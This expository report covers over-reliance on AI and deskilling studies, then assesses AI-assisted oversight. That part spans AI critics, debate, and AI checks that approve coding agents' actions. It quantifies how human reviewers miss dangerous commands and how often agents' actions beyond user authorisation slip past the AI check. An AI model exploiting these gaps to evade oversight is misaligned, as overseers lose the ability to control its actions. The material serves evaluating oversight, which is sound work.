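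People can also rely on a system too little. In a trial of 50 physicians, also covered by Sánchez, those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on difficult cases, and those without it had 74%. GPT-4, now an old model, scored 92% alone, so those physicians would have done better on average by adopting its answers.

The objection is less convincing when a person can easily find out that the system is wrong. Skitka's students had gauges on the same screen as the aid and knew that the gauges were accurate. The students with the aid steered no better than those without it, so there is no sign that paying less attention to the gauges improved their steering.

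Skipping a check can be rational for the user but bad for everyone else. At an error rate of 1%, checking took the programmer more time than it saved. Suppose each fault that gets through also wastes 900 minutes of customers' time, bringing the total to 1,000. A check then takes two minutes and saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 8 minutes. Skipping it is still sensible for the programmer, so the problem lies in how the job is arranged.

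Even where following the system is best for everyone, doing so undermines a safety case that counts the person as a separate safeguard, as the hospital monitor's maker counted the nurses' rounds. The organisation could still defend the system on its accuracy, but it would have to stop counting the person's review as a safeguard.

### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the system when its output is better than what the person would have done alone, and not following it when it is worse. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, explain that researchers often measure the first on correct outputs and the second on incorrect ones.

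This definition applies to each case in hindsight, which resolves much of the dispute about rationality. For someone who can't recognise a system's errors, always following it may be the best available policy, even though they will over-rely on it in some cases. An assessor can count those cases to learn how much harm better checking could prevent, without implying that the user was careless.

The acceptance rate, meaning the share of a system's suggestions that people accept, can't provide this count. Imagine two reviewers who each receive 100 suggestions, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong:

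| | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% |
| Reviewer B | 80 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90% |

Reviewer A accepts every good suggestion and rejects every error. Reviewer B accepts every error and rejects ten good suggestions, which is worse than accepting everything. Their acceptance rates are the same, so a manager who looked only at the rate would think they were equally careful. The rate also rises when the system improves, even if nobody changes how they check. It leaves out errors of omission, because the system makes no suggestion to accept or reject in those cases.

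A person who agrees with the system may not be relying on it, because they might have given the same answer alone. Researchers often account for this by recording the person's first answer before showing them the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, measures automation bias by counting how often wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares people at the West Point military academy with the general public, uses a similar method in an aircraft identification task. It counts how often people switch to wrong advice that contradicts their first answer.

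For numerical answers, researchers can use the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. If a nurse first estimates a patient's risk at 40%, the system suggests 60%, and the nurse settles on 55%, the weight is (55 − 40)/(60 − 40) = 0.75. That is over-reliance only if the nurse's first estimate was closer to the truth.

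Asking people for a first answer makes them think about the case before they see the advice, which many wouldn't do at work, so it will probably understate how much they over-rely in practice. It also doesn't reveal whether they would have noticed a problem that the system didn't flag. Randomly giving people the same cases with or without the system avoids both problems, but it takes more cases and shows only how often over-reliance occurs in the group, not which individual decisions it affected.

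Ibrahim and colleagues point out that reliance is harder to score when a language model gives long answers, because a user may accept one part and reject another, or absorb the model's framing over several turns. They suggest measuring how much of a draft users change and whether they open the sources. Neither measure is enough alone. A user can rewrite half of a report and leave its one false figure in place, so the assessor still needs to know where the errors are. Similarly, a long record of a user approving an AI agent's actions doesn't show how many of those actions a careful reviewer would have refused.

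## Measuring loss of skill

Planting errors in a system's output shows how people work while the system is running, but not how they would do without it. Finding that out requires taking the system away and measuring unassisted performance. Evaluations seldom account for how people's behaviour changes over repeated use. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that advise people and found that only 51 dealt with such changes in any way.

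### Losing, never acquiring and giving up

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, attributes deskilling to many acts of delegation, each of which may be reasonable. It treats deskilling as the most visible of three harms to trainees, because a deskilled trainee does badly on assessments they used to pass. Deskilling is also the simplest of the three to remedy in principle, by bringing back the practice that the AI replaced.

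A trainee who has always worked with AI has no earlier score for comparison. If that trainee never acquires the skill, a before-and-after test won't detect the problem, so the assessor needs to compare the trainee with people who learned without AI.

People can also keep a skill but stop using it when the work gets hard. A test that counts only correct answers can't distinguish someone who tried and failed from someone who gave up after ten seconds, so it should also record skipped tasks and time spent. Refresher training may do little for a person who could solve the problem but doesn't try.

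### The withdrawal design

In the basic design, the assessor tests people before they get the system, records how they perform while they use it, then takes it away and tests them again. A comparison group that never has the system takes the same tests at the same times. The loss of skill is the drop in the first group's score between the two tests, minus the drop in the comparison group's score.

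The comparison group matters because people improve with practice. Suppose users of a system fall from 80% to 76% on an unassisted test, while the comparison group rises from 80% to 86%. The users score 10 points lower than they would have without the system, but testing only the users before and after would show a drop of just 4 points.

People's performance while using a system can differ from their later performance without it, so skill loss should be measured with an unassisted test. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases and could ask for AI help only in the second. Those who never asked improved substantially between the first phase and the last. In the last phase they solved 3.86 items a minute, compared with 3.42 for those who had asked. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so AI did not necessarily cause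 the whole gap. But those who asked were 0.22 items a minute slower in the last phase than in the second, while those who never asked were 0.15 faster.

Wang and Baiocchi define the "skilling effect" as the difference between people who have just lost a system after using it all along and people who never had it. A negative value indicates deskilling. To measure it, they would randomly assign people to have the system throughout, never have it, start late or stop early. These invented detection rates, all from the same day six months into a trial, show what the extra groups reveal:

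| Group | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Never had the system | 70% |
| Using it for the first time | 82% |
| Has used it for six months | 78% |
| Used it for six months and has just lost it | 64% |

An ordinary trial compares only the first and third rows and shows a gain of 8 points. With all four rows, the assessor can see that the gain was 12 points on first use, that 4 of those points have worn off, and that users now do 6 points worse without the system than if they had never had it. People who stop using the system early keep working unassisted until the trial ends, so the assessor can also check whether they recover their skill. However, spreading participants over more groups makes the estimate of the overall benefit less precise, and Wang and Baiocchi suggest considering the ordinary two-group trial when participants are few.

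Many trials switch the system on or off at random for each case. This is efficient, but the people who handle the unassisted cases use the system the rest of the time. If using it has made them worse at working without it, the trial exaggerates the system's benefit.

### Two colonoscopy studies

Adenomas are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and a doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced an AI aid. The aid switched on automatically on randomly scheduled days and stayed off on others, and the main result counted only colonoscopies done without it. The 19 doctors had each performed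 more than 2,000 colonoscopies, yet their unassisted detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

That is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about 21% in relative terms. News reports have used both figures. The Hospitalist quoted a "6% absolute decrease", while *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse at spotting abnormalities* (Rogelberg, 2025) gave the relative one. A reader who sees only "6%" may take it as a relative fall, which would have left the rate at 26.7%. Neither figure measures how many more adenomas the doctors missed. If 40% of the patients had an adenoma, the doctors went from missing 29% of those patients to missing 44%.

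The study had no group of doctors who never used AI, so another change that winter could explain the fall. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed to the rise in workload, from 795 procedures in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Poland had suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers detection, but more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after adjusting for age and sex.

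Detection on the days with AI was 25.3%, also lower than before the centres had the aid, though that difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload would produce this pattern because it affects every procedure, but so would deskilling if the aid only partly made up for doctors searching less carefully. Either way, in a trial run in those months, AI would have appeared to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some published trials may have overstated the benefit of AI for this reason.

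*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several published objections to the study. One is that a real loss of skill should have reduced the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy, but that number did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds because the number still fell by about 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, almost the same proportion as the detection rate. Counts vary more from patient to patient, so a larger sample is needed to show a significant fall. The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, which stayed at about 0.06 per procedure, though the study was too small to rule out a fall of nearly half.

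In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of a different AI aid. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when the study began, and six had done more. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. They saw no significant change between the phases before and after AI use.

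The table gives odds ratios, which compare the odds of finding something after exposure with the odds before. A value of 1 means no change, and a value below 1 means the odds fell.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Outcome | At least one adenoma or cancer, of any size | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, as judged by the doctor |
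| Timing of the later unassisted procedures | Days without AI, while doctors still used it on other days | After the doctors had stopped using AI |
| Unassisted procedures, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,753 and 1,521 |
| Detection, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 29.7% and 30.0% (experienced: 28.3% and 27.2%) |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.95 (0.82 to 1.11); experienced: 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
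| Group that never had AI | None | None |

The two results don't necessarily conflict. The fairest comparison is between the experienced doctors, and the intervals for their odds ratios overlap from 0.76 to 0.89. An odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall of about 5 points among the experienced Norwegians, so the Norwegian data are evidence against a fall as large as the Polish estimate but not against one slightly smaller. Dividing the Norwegian odds ratio by the Polish one gives 1.35, with an interval of roughly 0.98 to 1.86, so chance could, barely, explain the whole difference.

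The studies also covered different situations. The Polish doctors switched between days with and without AI, and may have searched less carefully on the days without it. The Norwegians had stopped using AI altogether, and the final phase lasted long enough for them to get back into the habit of searching alone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is withdrawn. An assessor could test this by looking separately at each doctor's first 20 or so procedures after withdrawal.

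The timing of tests matters in other work too. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which people checked claims with AI help over several weeks. Their accuracy before they used AI in each session did not detectably improve, while their accuracy on new claims just after using it fell from week to week.

Another possible explanation is the size of the growths. In a trial Sánchez describes, most of the extra adenomas that doctors found with AI were under 10 mm. If doctors who rely on AI become worse mainly at spotting very small adenomas, the Polish measure would detect the loss, but the Norwegian one would miss most of it. Such a loss would also fit the unchanged rate of advanced adenomas in Poland, and it would be less dangerous. Nobody has tested this directly.

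Finally, the experienced Norwegian doctors may not have relied on the aid enough to lose skill. They found polyps in 28.3% of procedures before they had it and 26.7% with it. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the aid, but the last phase came on average 17 months after the first, and ordinary learning in that time could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues that found no decline in unassisted detection, but it has the same problem.

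For now, assessors should treat it as a real possibility that doctors who routinely use AI perform several points worse on days without it, but should not assume that the drop lasts after they stop using AI.

### How many procedures a study needs

To detect a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂ with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the fall is real, each period needs about

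*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting the Polish fall takes 7.85 × (0.203 + 0.174) / 0.06² = 822 procedures per period, or 825 with a slightly more exact formula. The Polish study had 795 procedures in one period and 648 in the other, which gives a power of about 75%. A fall half as large would need about 3,400 per period. Adding a comparison group of the same size doubles the number each group needs, because the assessor is comparing two changes, each with its own random error. Detecting the Polish fall would then take about 6,600 procedures in all.

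These figures treat every procedure as independent, but some doctors improve and others decline for reasons unrelated to AI. If each doctor performs *m* procedures per period, the required number grows by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Here ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from individual doctors drifting up or down between periods. The values of ρ below are invented:

| Doctors | ρ | Procedures needed per period |
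|---|---|---|
| Any number | 0 | 825 |
| 19 | 0.01 | 1,440 |
| 19 | 0.02 | 6,140 |
| 40 | 0.02 | 1,380 |

With 19 doctors and a ρ above about 0.023, no number of procedures would be enough, because the assessor would know each doctor's change precisely but have too few doctors to tell a general decline from individual drift. Recruiting more doctors helps much more than observing the same ones for longer.

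The Norwegian researchers planned for at least 688 procedures per phase in each experience group, to detect a rise from 30% to 35%. The usual formula gives 1,376 per phase. By that standard, the 13 doctors together performed enough procedures, but neither group did on its own. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer in the last phase.

A hospital can't reliably measure a change in one doctor's skill this way. With 100 procedures in each phase and a detection rate near 28%, chance alone can move a doctor's rate by about 12 percentage points in either direction. Pedersen and colleagues report that six of their doctors "deskilled" and five "upskilled", but a similar split would be likely even if nobody's skill had changed. A hospital could assess individuals better by giving them all the same recorded examinations with known findings.

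### What pilots lose

A single detection rate also may not show which part of a skill has faded. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental work of manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument.

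The researchers had no measurements from before the pilots began flying automated aircraft, so they could not show that automation caused these weaknesses. The pattern still helps in deciding what to test. An airline that checked only whether its pilots could land by hand would have missed the larger problem. By analogy, a test of programmers who use an AI assistant should cover finding the cause of a failure as well as writing code.

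### Skills that people never acquire

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment with 52 programmers who had never used a particular Python library. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because those without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

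Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant. Four participants who left all the coding to it averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65% and took just two and a half minutes longer. These groups are small, and the participants chose their own approach, so more capable or curious programmers may have asked better questions. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an old model, and people used it through a chat window. The researchers expect a larger loss with agents that write code without needing a carefully worded question.

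Participants told to work without AI may use it anyway, which makes the measured loss of skill smaller. In the first of the researchers' early trials, 35% of the comparison group did so, and about 25% still did after stricter instructions. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. If 35% of a comparison group secretly use AI and learn as little as the AI group, a true gap of 17 points would be measured as 11.

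A system's design can change how much people learn. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chat interface, some with a tutor version, and some with only their books and notes. The tutor version drew on input from teachers and was meant to give hints without revealing the answer, according to the university publication Knowledge at Wharton. The ordinary chatbot improved students' practice work, but once they lost access to it, their grades were 17% lower than those of students who had never had it. The tutor version largely avoided this harm.

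PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the trial covered four 90-minute sessions, so it provides little evidence about the effects of years of use. Training with AI also doesn't always reduce skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with an AI aid performed better colonoscopies later, although the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. An aid that points out a growth the trainee has missed may teach them what to look for, whereas a chatbot that supplies the answer lets the student skip the practice.

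### Losing the will to persist

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, either alone or with an assistant based on GPT-5 that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the comparison group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

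The researchers probably overestimated the gap because of how they excluded people. To stay in the analysis, participants had to solve at least three of the first 12 problems, and the AI group could do so by copying answers. The researchers excluded 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the AI group kept more of its weak solvers. If the 43 would have solved 10% of the final problems, the full comparison group would have averaged 57%, and the gap would have almost disappeared.

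Liu and colleagues corrected this in the second experiment, with 667 people, by giving everyone a short test before the AI appeared and basing exclusions on that test. The two groups then lost similar shares of their participants, about 12% and 13%. The effect was smaller than in the first experiment: the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the comparison group solved 77%. The AI group skipped 10% and the comparison group 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The third experiment used reading comprehension. The AI group solved 76% of the problems and skipped 8%, while the comparison group solved 89% and skipped 1%.

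In the second experiment, people who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this doesn't show that hints are harmless, but it agrees with the result for the tutor in Turkey.

The evidence that AI makes people give up is therefore weaker than the evidence that it lowers their scores. Sessions lasted about 15 minutes, the final problems came immediately afterwards, and participants lost no money by skipping problems because pay didn't depend on correct answers. Some of the effect may be annoyance at losing a helpful tool, which could pass within minutes. But a similar loss of effort could explain the Polish result. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. If so, the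 doctors may still have had the skill, and their detection rate might recover quickly if they knew they would be working without AI permanently.

### Is lost skill harmless if the system is always available?

People have given up many skills to machines without much regret, and maintaining a skill takes time. A sceptic may ask why anyone should spend that time practising if the system is always available.

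The sceptic has a good case if only averages matter. Suppose a clinician finds 80% of growths unaided and 90% with an aid, and after some years finds only 60% unaided. The clinician still finds more growths on average than before using the aid, as long as it is running more than two thirds of the time. If it runs 99% of the time, average detection is 89.7%. How much an outage matters depends on whether the work can wait. A clinic can postpone a colonoscopy until the next day, but a pilot whose automation fails still has to land. An outage at a shared supplier could also affect many hospitals on the same day, leaving none to take the others' patients.

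The calculation assumes, however, that performance with the aid stays at 90% while the clinician's own skill declines. Whether it does depends on how many of the aid's misses the clinician still catches, as with the nurses and the hospital monitor. If the aid alone catches 75% of growths, and the clinician goes from finding 60% of the growths it misses to finding 10%, the combined rate drops from 90% to 77.5%, which is worse than the clinician's original 80%. Loss of skill can therefore do harm even when the aid is always on, if the system still depends on a person to catch what it misses.

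Unusual cases also depend on the doctor's own skill. About 13% of the procedures in the Norwegian study were on patients with inflammatory bowel disease. Pedersen and colleagues warn that abnormal tissue can look different in these patients, and that the aid's training data may not have prepared it to recognise such tissue. The doctor may therefore get little help from the aid with these patients. People also need skill to check a system's work, and the programmers who learned with AI were weakest at finding errors.

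An organisation can reasonably accept the loss of a skill if the work can wait during an outage, the system handles the full range of cases, and nobody needs the skill to check its output or to learn something else. Spelling and routine arithmetic may meet these conditions for an experienced accountant, but they don't for a child, because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a child who can't handle fractions will struggle with algebra. If any condition isn't met, the hazard entry should name it, and the organisation should schedule an unassisted test and consider regular practice without the system.

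The need to train successors is the easiest to overlook, because tests of current staff won't reveal it. A hospital's senior doctors may keep their skill for 20 years and pass every unassisted test. If the juniors have always worked with the aid and nobody has tested them without it, the hospital may discover only when the seniors retire that no one left can do the work unaided or teach it.

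## Checking human oversight that relies on AI help

People increasingly use one AI system to help check the work of another. Often there is too much work for people to check alone. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) warned that coding agents soon produce more code than people can oversee thoroughly. A single output can also be too long to check, as when an agent works for hours and runs hundreds of commands. Other outputs are too hard to judge. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had experienced contractors review AI-written code. The contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer and still caught far fewer planted bugs than an AI critic did.

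Researchers call human oversight that relies on AI help "scalable oversight" or "amplified oversight". It can bring back the problem it is meant to solve, because people may over-rely on the AI that helps them check.

### What the AI does and what the person still does

| Form of help | What the AI does | What the person still contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | Lists possible flaws in an output | Rejects false alarms and looks for flaws missing from the list |
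| Summary or evidence | Condenses a long record or gathers sources | Draws the conclusion and decides when to open the original |
| Debate | Argues for two opposing answers | Decides which answer is right |
| Flagging | Picks out suspicious or uncertain cases | Judges those cases |
| Delegated approval | Allows or blocks each action an agent wants to take | Sets the rules and handles the cases the AI passes on |

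When an AI critiques an output, a diligent person can still find a flaw the AI missed, because they can read the whole output. But if the AI chooses which cases to flag for review, even a perfect reviewer can't find a flaw in a case that never reaches them. A summary falls in between, since the reader can open the original but may see no reason to.

People have the least to do when they delegate approval to an AI. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding tool can use a separate agent, instead of the user, to approve or deny actions that cross the boundary of a restricted workspace. In the equivalent "auto mode" of Anthropic's Claude Code, the user resumes approving actions only if the AI check blocks three in a row or 20 in a session.

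### The dependence calculation

Suppose an AI critic misses 10% of flaws and a person working alone misses 30%. If the two miss flaws independently, 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% get through. If the person relaxes and misses 90% of what the critic missed, 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% get through. For 1,000 flaws:

| Arrangement | Missed by the critic | Of these, caught by the person | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | – | – | 300 |
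| Critic alone | 100 | – | 100 |
| Critic and independent person | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Critic and relaxed person | 100 | 10 | 90 |

As with the nurses and the hospital monitor, the relaxed arrangement still performs better than the person alone, but a safety case based on the 3% figure is wrong by a factor of three.

The team's overall score makes it hard to see how much the human reviewer contributes. A reviewer who accepts the AI critic's list and reads nothing else scores 90%, and a relaxed reviewer scores 91%. An assessor needs to know what share of the critic's misses the reviewer catches, which is 70% for the more careful reviewer and 10% for the relaxed one.

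Measuring how often people catch flaws that the critic misses takes many trials if the flaws are chosen at random, because only one in ten will get past the critic. Planting flaws that the critic is known to miss reduces the number of trials needed. McAleese and colleagues did something similar to train their critic. Contractors added subtle bugs to code and checked that the critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

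A low figure doesn't prove that the person relaxed, since flaws that a critic misses may be hard for anyone to find. The assessor also has to measure how many of the same flaws people miss without the AI, as in the experiment with the British radiology readers.

### Why both checks miss the same flaws

Some bugs are harder for both people and AI to find, and this alone makes the two kinds of reviewer tend to miss the same bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 bugs from public software projects. Human reviewers had caught half of them before the code was added to the project, and people discovered the other half only later. The best AI reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, but only 64.2% of those they had missed. Human reviewers had caught 102 (36%) of the 281 bugs that the AI missed, compared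 with 50% of the whole set.

Together, people and AI caught 82.1% of the bugs. If their misses had been independent, they would have caught about 86%. The human reviews came from the projects' histories, not from people working with this AI reviewer, so the shortfall can't be explained by people checking less carefully because they had its help. The real overlap between human and AI misses is probably larger, because the collection can't include bugs that nobody has ever found.

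Training can add to the overlap. Developers often train a critic on people's ratings, and raters can't reward it for finding a flaw they don't recognise. McAleese and colleagues gave this as a reason for planting bugs, since the raters then knew what the critic should have found. A critic built from the same model as the system it checks may also share that system's errors, for example about how a software library behaves. Its average miss rate would then be a poor guide to how often it misses that system's errors, so an assessor should ask for a test on those errors.

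Human and AI reviewers may also rely on the same misleading information. Yang and colleagues found cases where AI reviewers trusted a wrong description of a code change. A human reviewer who starts from such a description can make the same mistake, and the AI that wrote the code may have written the description too.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one saw first, affects only the person. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted faults in small programs and had 29 developers review them. GPT-4's reviews identified an average of 42% of the faults, and developers working alone found a median of 50%. Two such checks, if independent, should together find roughly 1 − 0.58 × 0.5 = 71%, but developers who started from the AI's review also found a median of 50%.

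The developers who received an AI review commented mostly on the lines it pointed to, while those without one commented more widely across the code. This difference suggests anchoring, whereas the 50% figure alone could have arisen because the AI found only faults the developers would have noticed anyway. The developers with AI reviews weren't rushing, since they took a median of 42 minutes, compared with 37 for unaided reviews. The experiment included only 72 reviews and used a model that is now old, so it is better evidence that anchoring happens than of how large it is today.

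### Experiments with assisted judges

In McAleese and colleagues' study, teams of contractors and AI critics caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. The contractors often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own. They helped filter out false alarms, but it would have been a mistake to count them as a second search for bugs in a safety case.

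Google DeepMind's work on fact-checking shows that people can add more than this if they get the right cases and the right kind of help. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI system and paid raters judge whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' verdict on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

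The researchers then tested nine forms of help on the difficult sentences. Raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning did better than unaided raters where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, so they gained little overall. When raters saw only the search results and quotations the AI had found, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where its verdict was right and did not fall where it was wrong. With this help, the combined accuracy reached 91.3%.

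Some of that last gain may have come from practice, because the final group included people from the earlier rounds. In a later round, unaided raters had improved to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped raters, and showing them the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate. An organisation that tested a form of AI help on new reviewers should therefore test it again on experienced ones.

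Debate has had mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked human judges to choose between two statements about unfamiliar technology. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two AI systems, but did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. Accuracy started below 50% because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. Debate corrected some of these beliefs, but it is still a weak safeguard, since guessing would give 50% accuracy. Weighted voting among several judges reached 65.3%.

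In Jain and colleagues' version, debate neither misled the raters nor helped them. It gave them twice as much text as any other form of help, and they may have ignored it. Replacing the human judge with an AI isn't a reliable solution either. In one of Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

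### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents provide much larger samples of people at work. Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. We can't tell from an acceptance rate whether people are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits, so they do look closely at some things.

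To find out what users miss, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The share they stopped was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The AI check used in auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

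| | AI check blocked | AI check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the AI check allowed, or 5%. An organisation that assumed the two checks were independent would have expected the testers to catch 16. The testers didn't see the AI's verdicts, so they couldn't have relaxed because of them. The overlap came from commands that were hard to recognise as dangerous. In this setting, adding the human check to the AI check would have reduced the share of commands let through only from 11% to 10.4%.

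Anthropic was testing its own product to support a change in its default setting, and the testers weren't working on code they cared about. Users might check more carefully when their own database is at risk. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering article by Anthropic, is more cautious. It reports that the AI check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, though with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The article calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, but the later experiment suggests that few people do.

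Approval habits also change with experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong.

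That could be a sensible way to divide attention, and the rise in interruptions is evidence against simple complacency. But people who distrust the tool may stop using it long before their 750th session, which would raise the average without anyone changing their habits. The figures also don't show whether users interrupt at the right moments. An interruption works only if the user notices the problem in time, and some actions, such as deleting a production database, take effect immediately.

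Many users have largely removed the human check themselves. By June 2026, almost half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. An assessor who reads that "the user approves every command" should check the settings people use.

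### When code output doubles

Time pressure can weaken human review even when nobody trusts the AI more than before. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes). By April 2026, output per developer had roughly doubled. The total number of changes had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold.

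| Share of changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The amount of code that no human reviews has grown faster than these shares, because the company also makes more changes. For every 100 changes it made at the start, 11 had no human reviewer. It now makes about 310 changes in the same time, and 32% of them, or 99, have none, which is nine times as many. But reviewers also write comments on more changes than before, about 65 compared with 39.

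The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. This is the best evidence here that an organisation can shift much of its review to AI without a sudden fall in quality. There are several possible explanations. Human review may have caught few serious faults in the first place, the AI reviewers may have caught them instead, or the new code may have contained fewer. But developers revert a change only if somebody notices a problem and traces it to that change. He and colleagues point out that the revert rate leaves out many defects and incidents, as well as code that becomes hard to maintain. The company could learn more by having people thoroughly examine a random sample of the changes that only AI reviewed.

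*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted human review comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. The share of other changes that got a human review stayed at about 80%, so a manager who tracked only that share would have missed the decline. The decline doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers were less careful, since AI tools may now fix small problems before a person sees the code. Some of the other changes probably used AI without leaving a trace.

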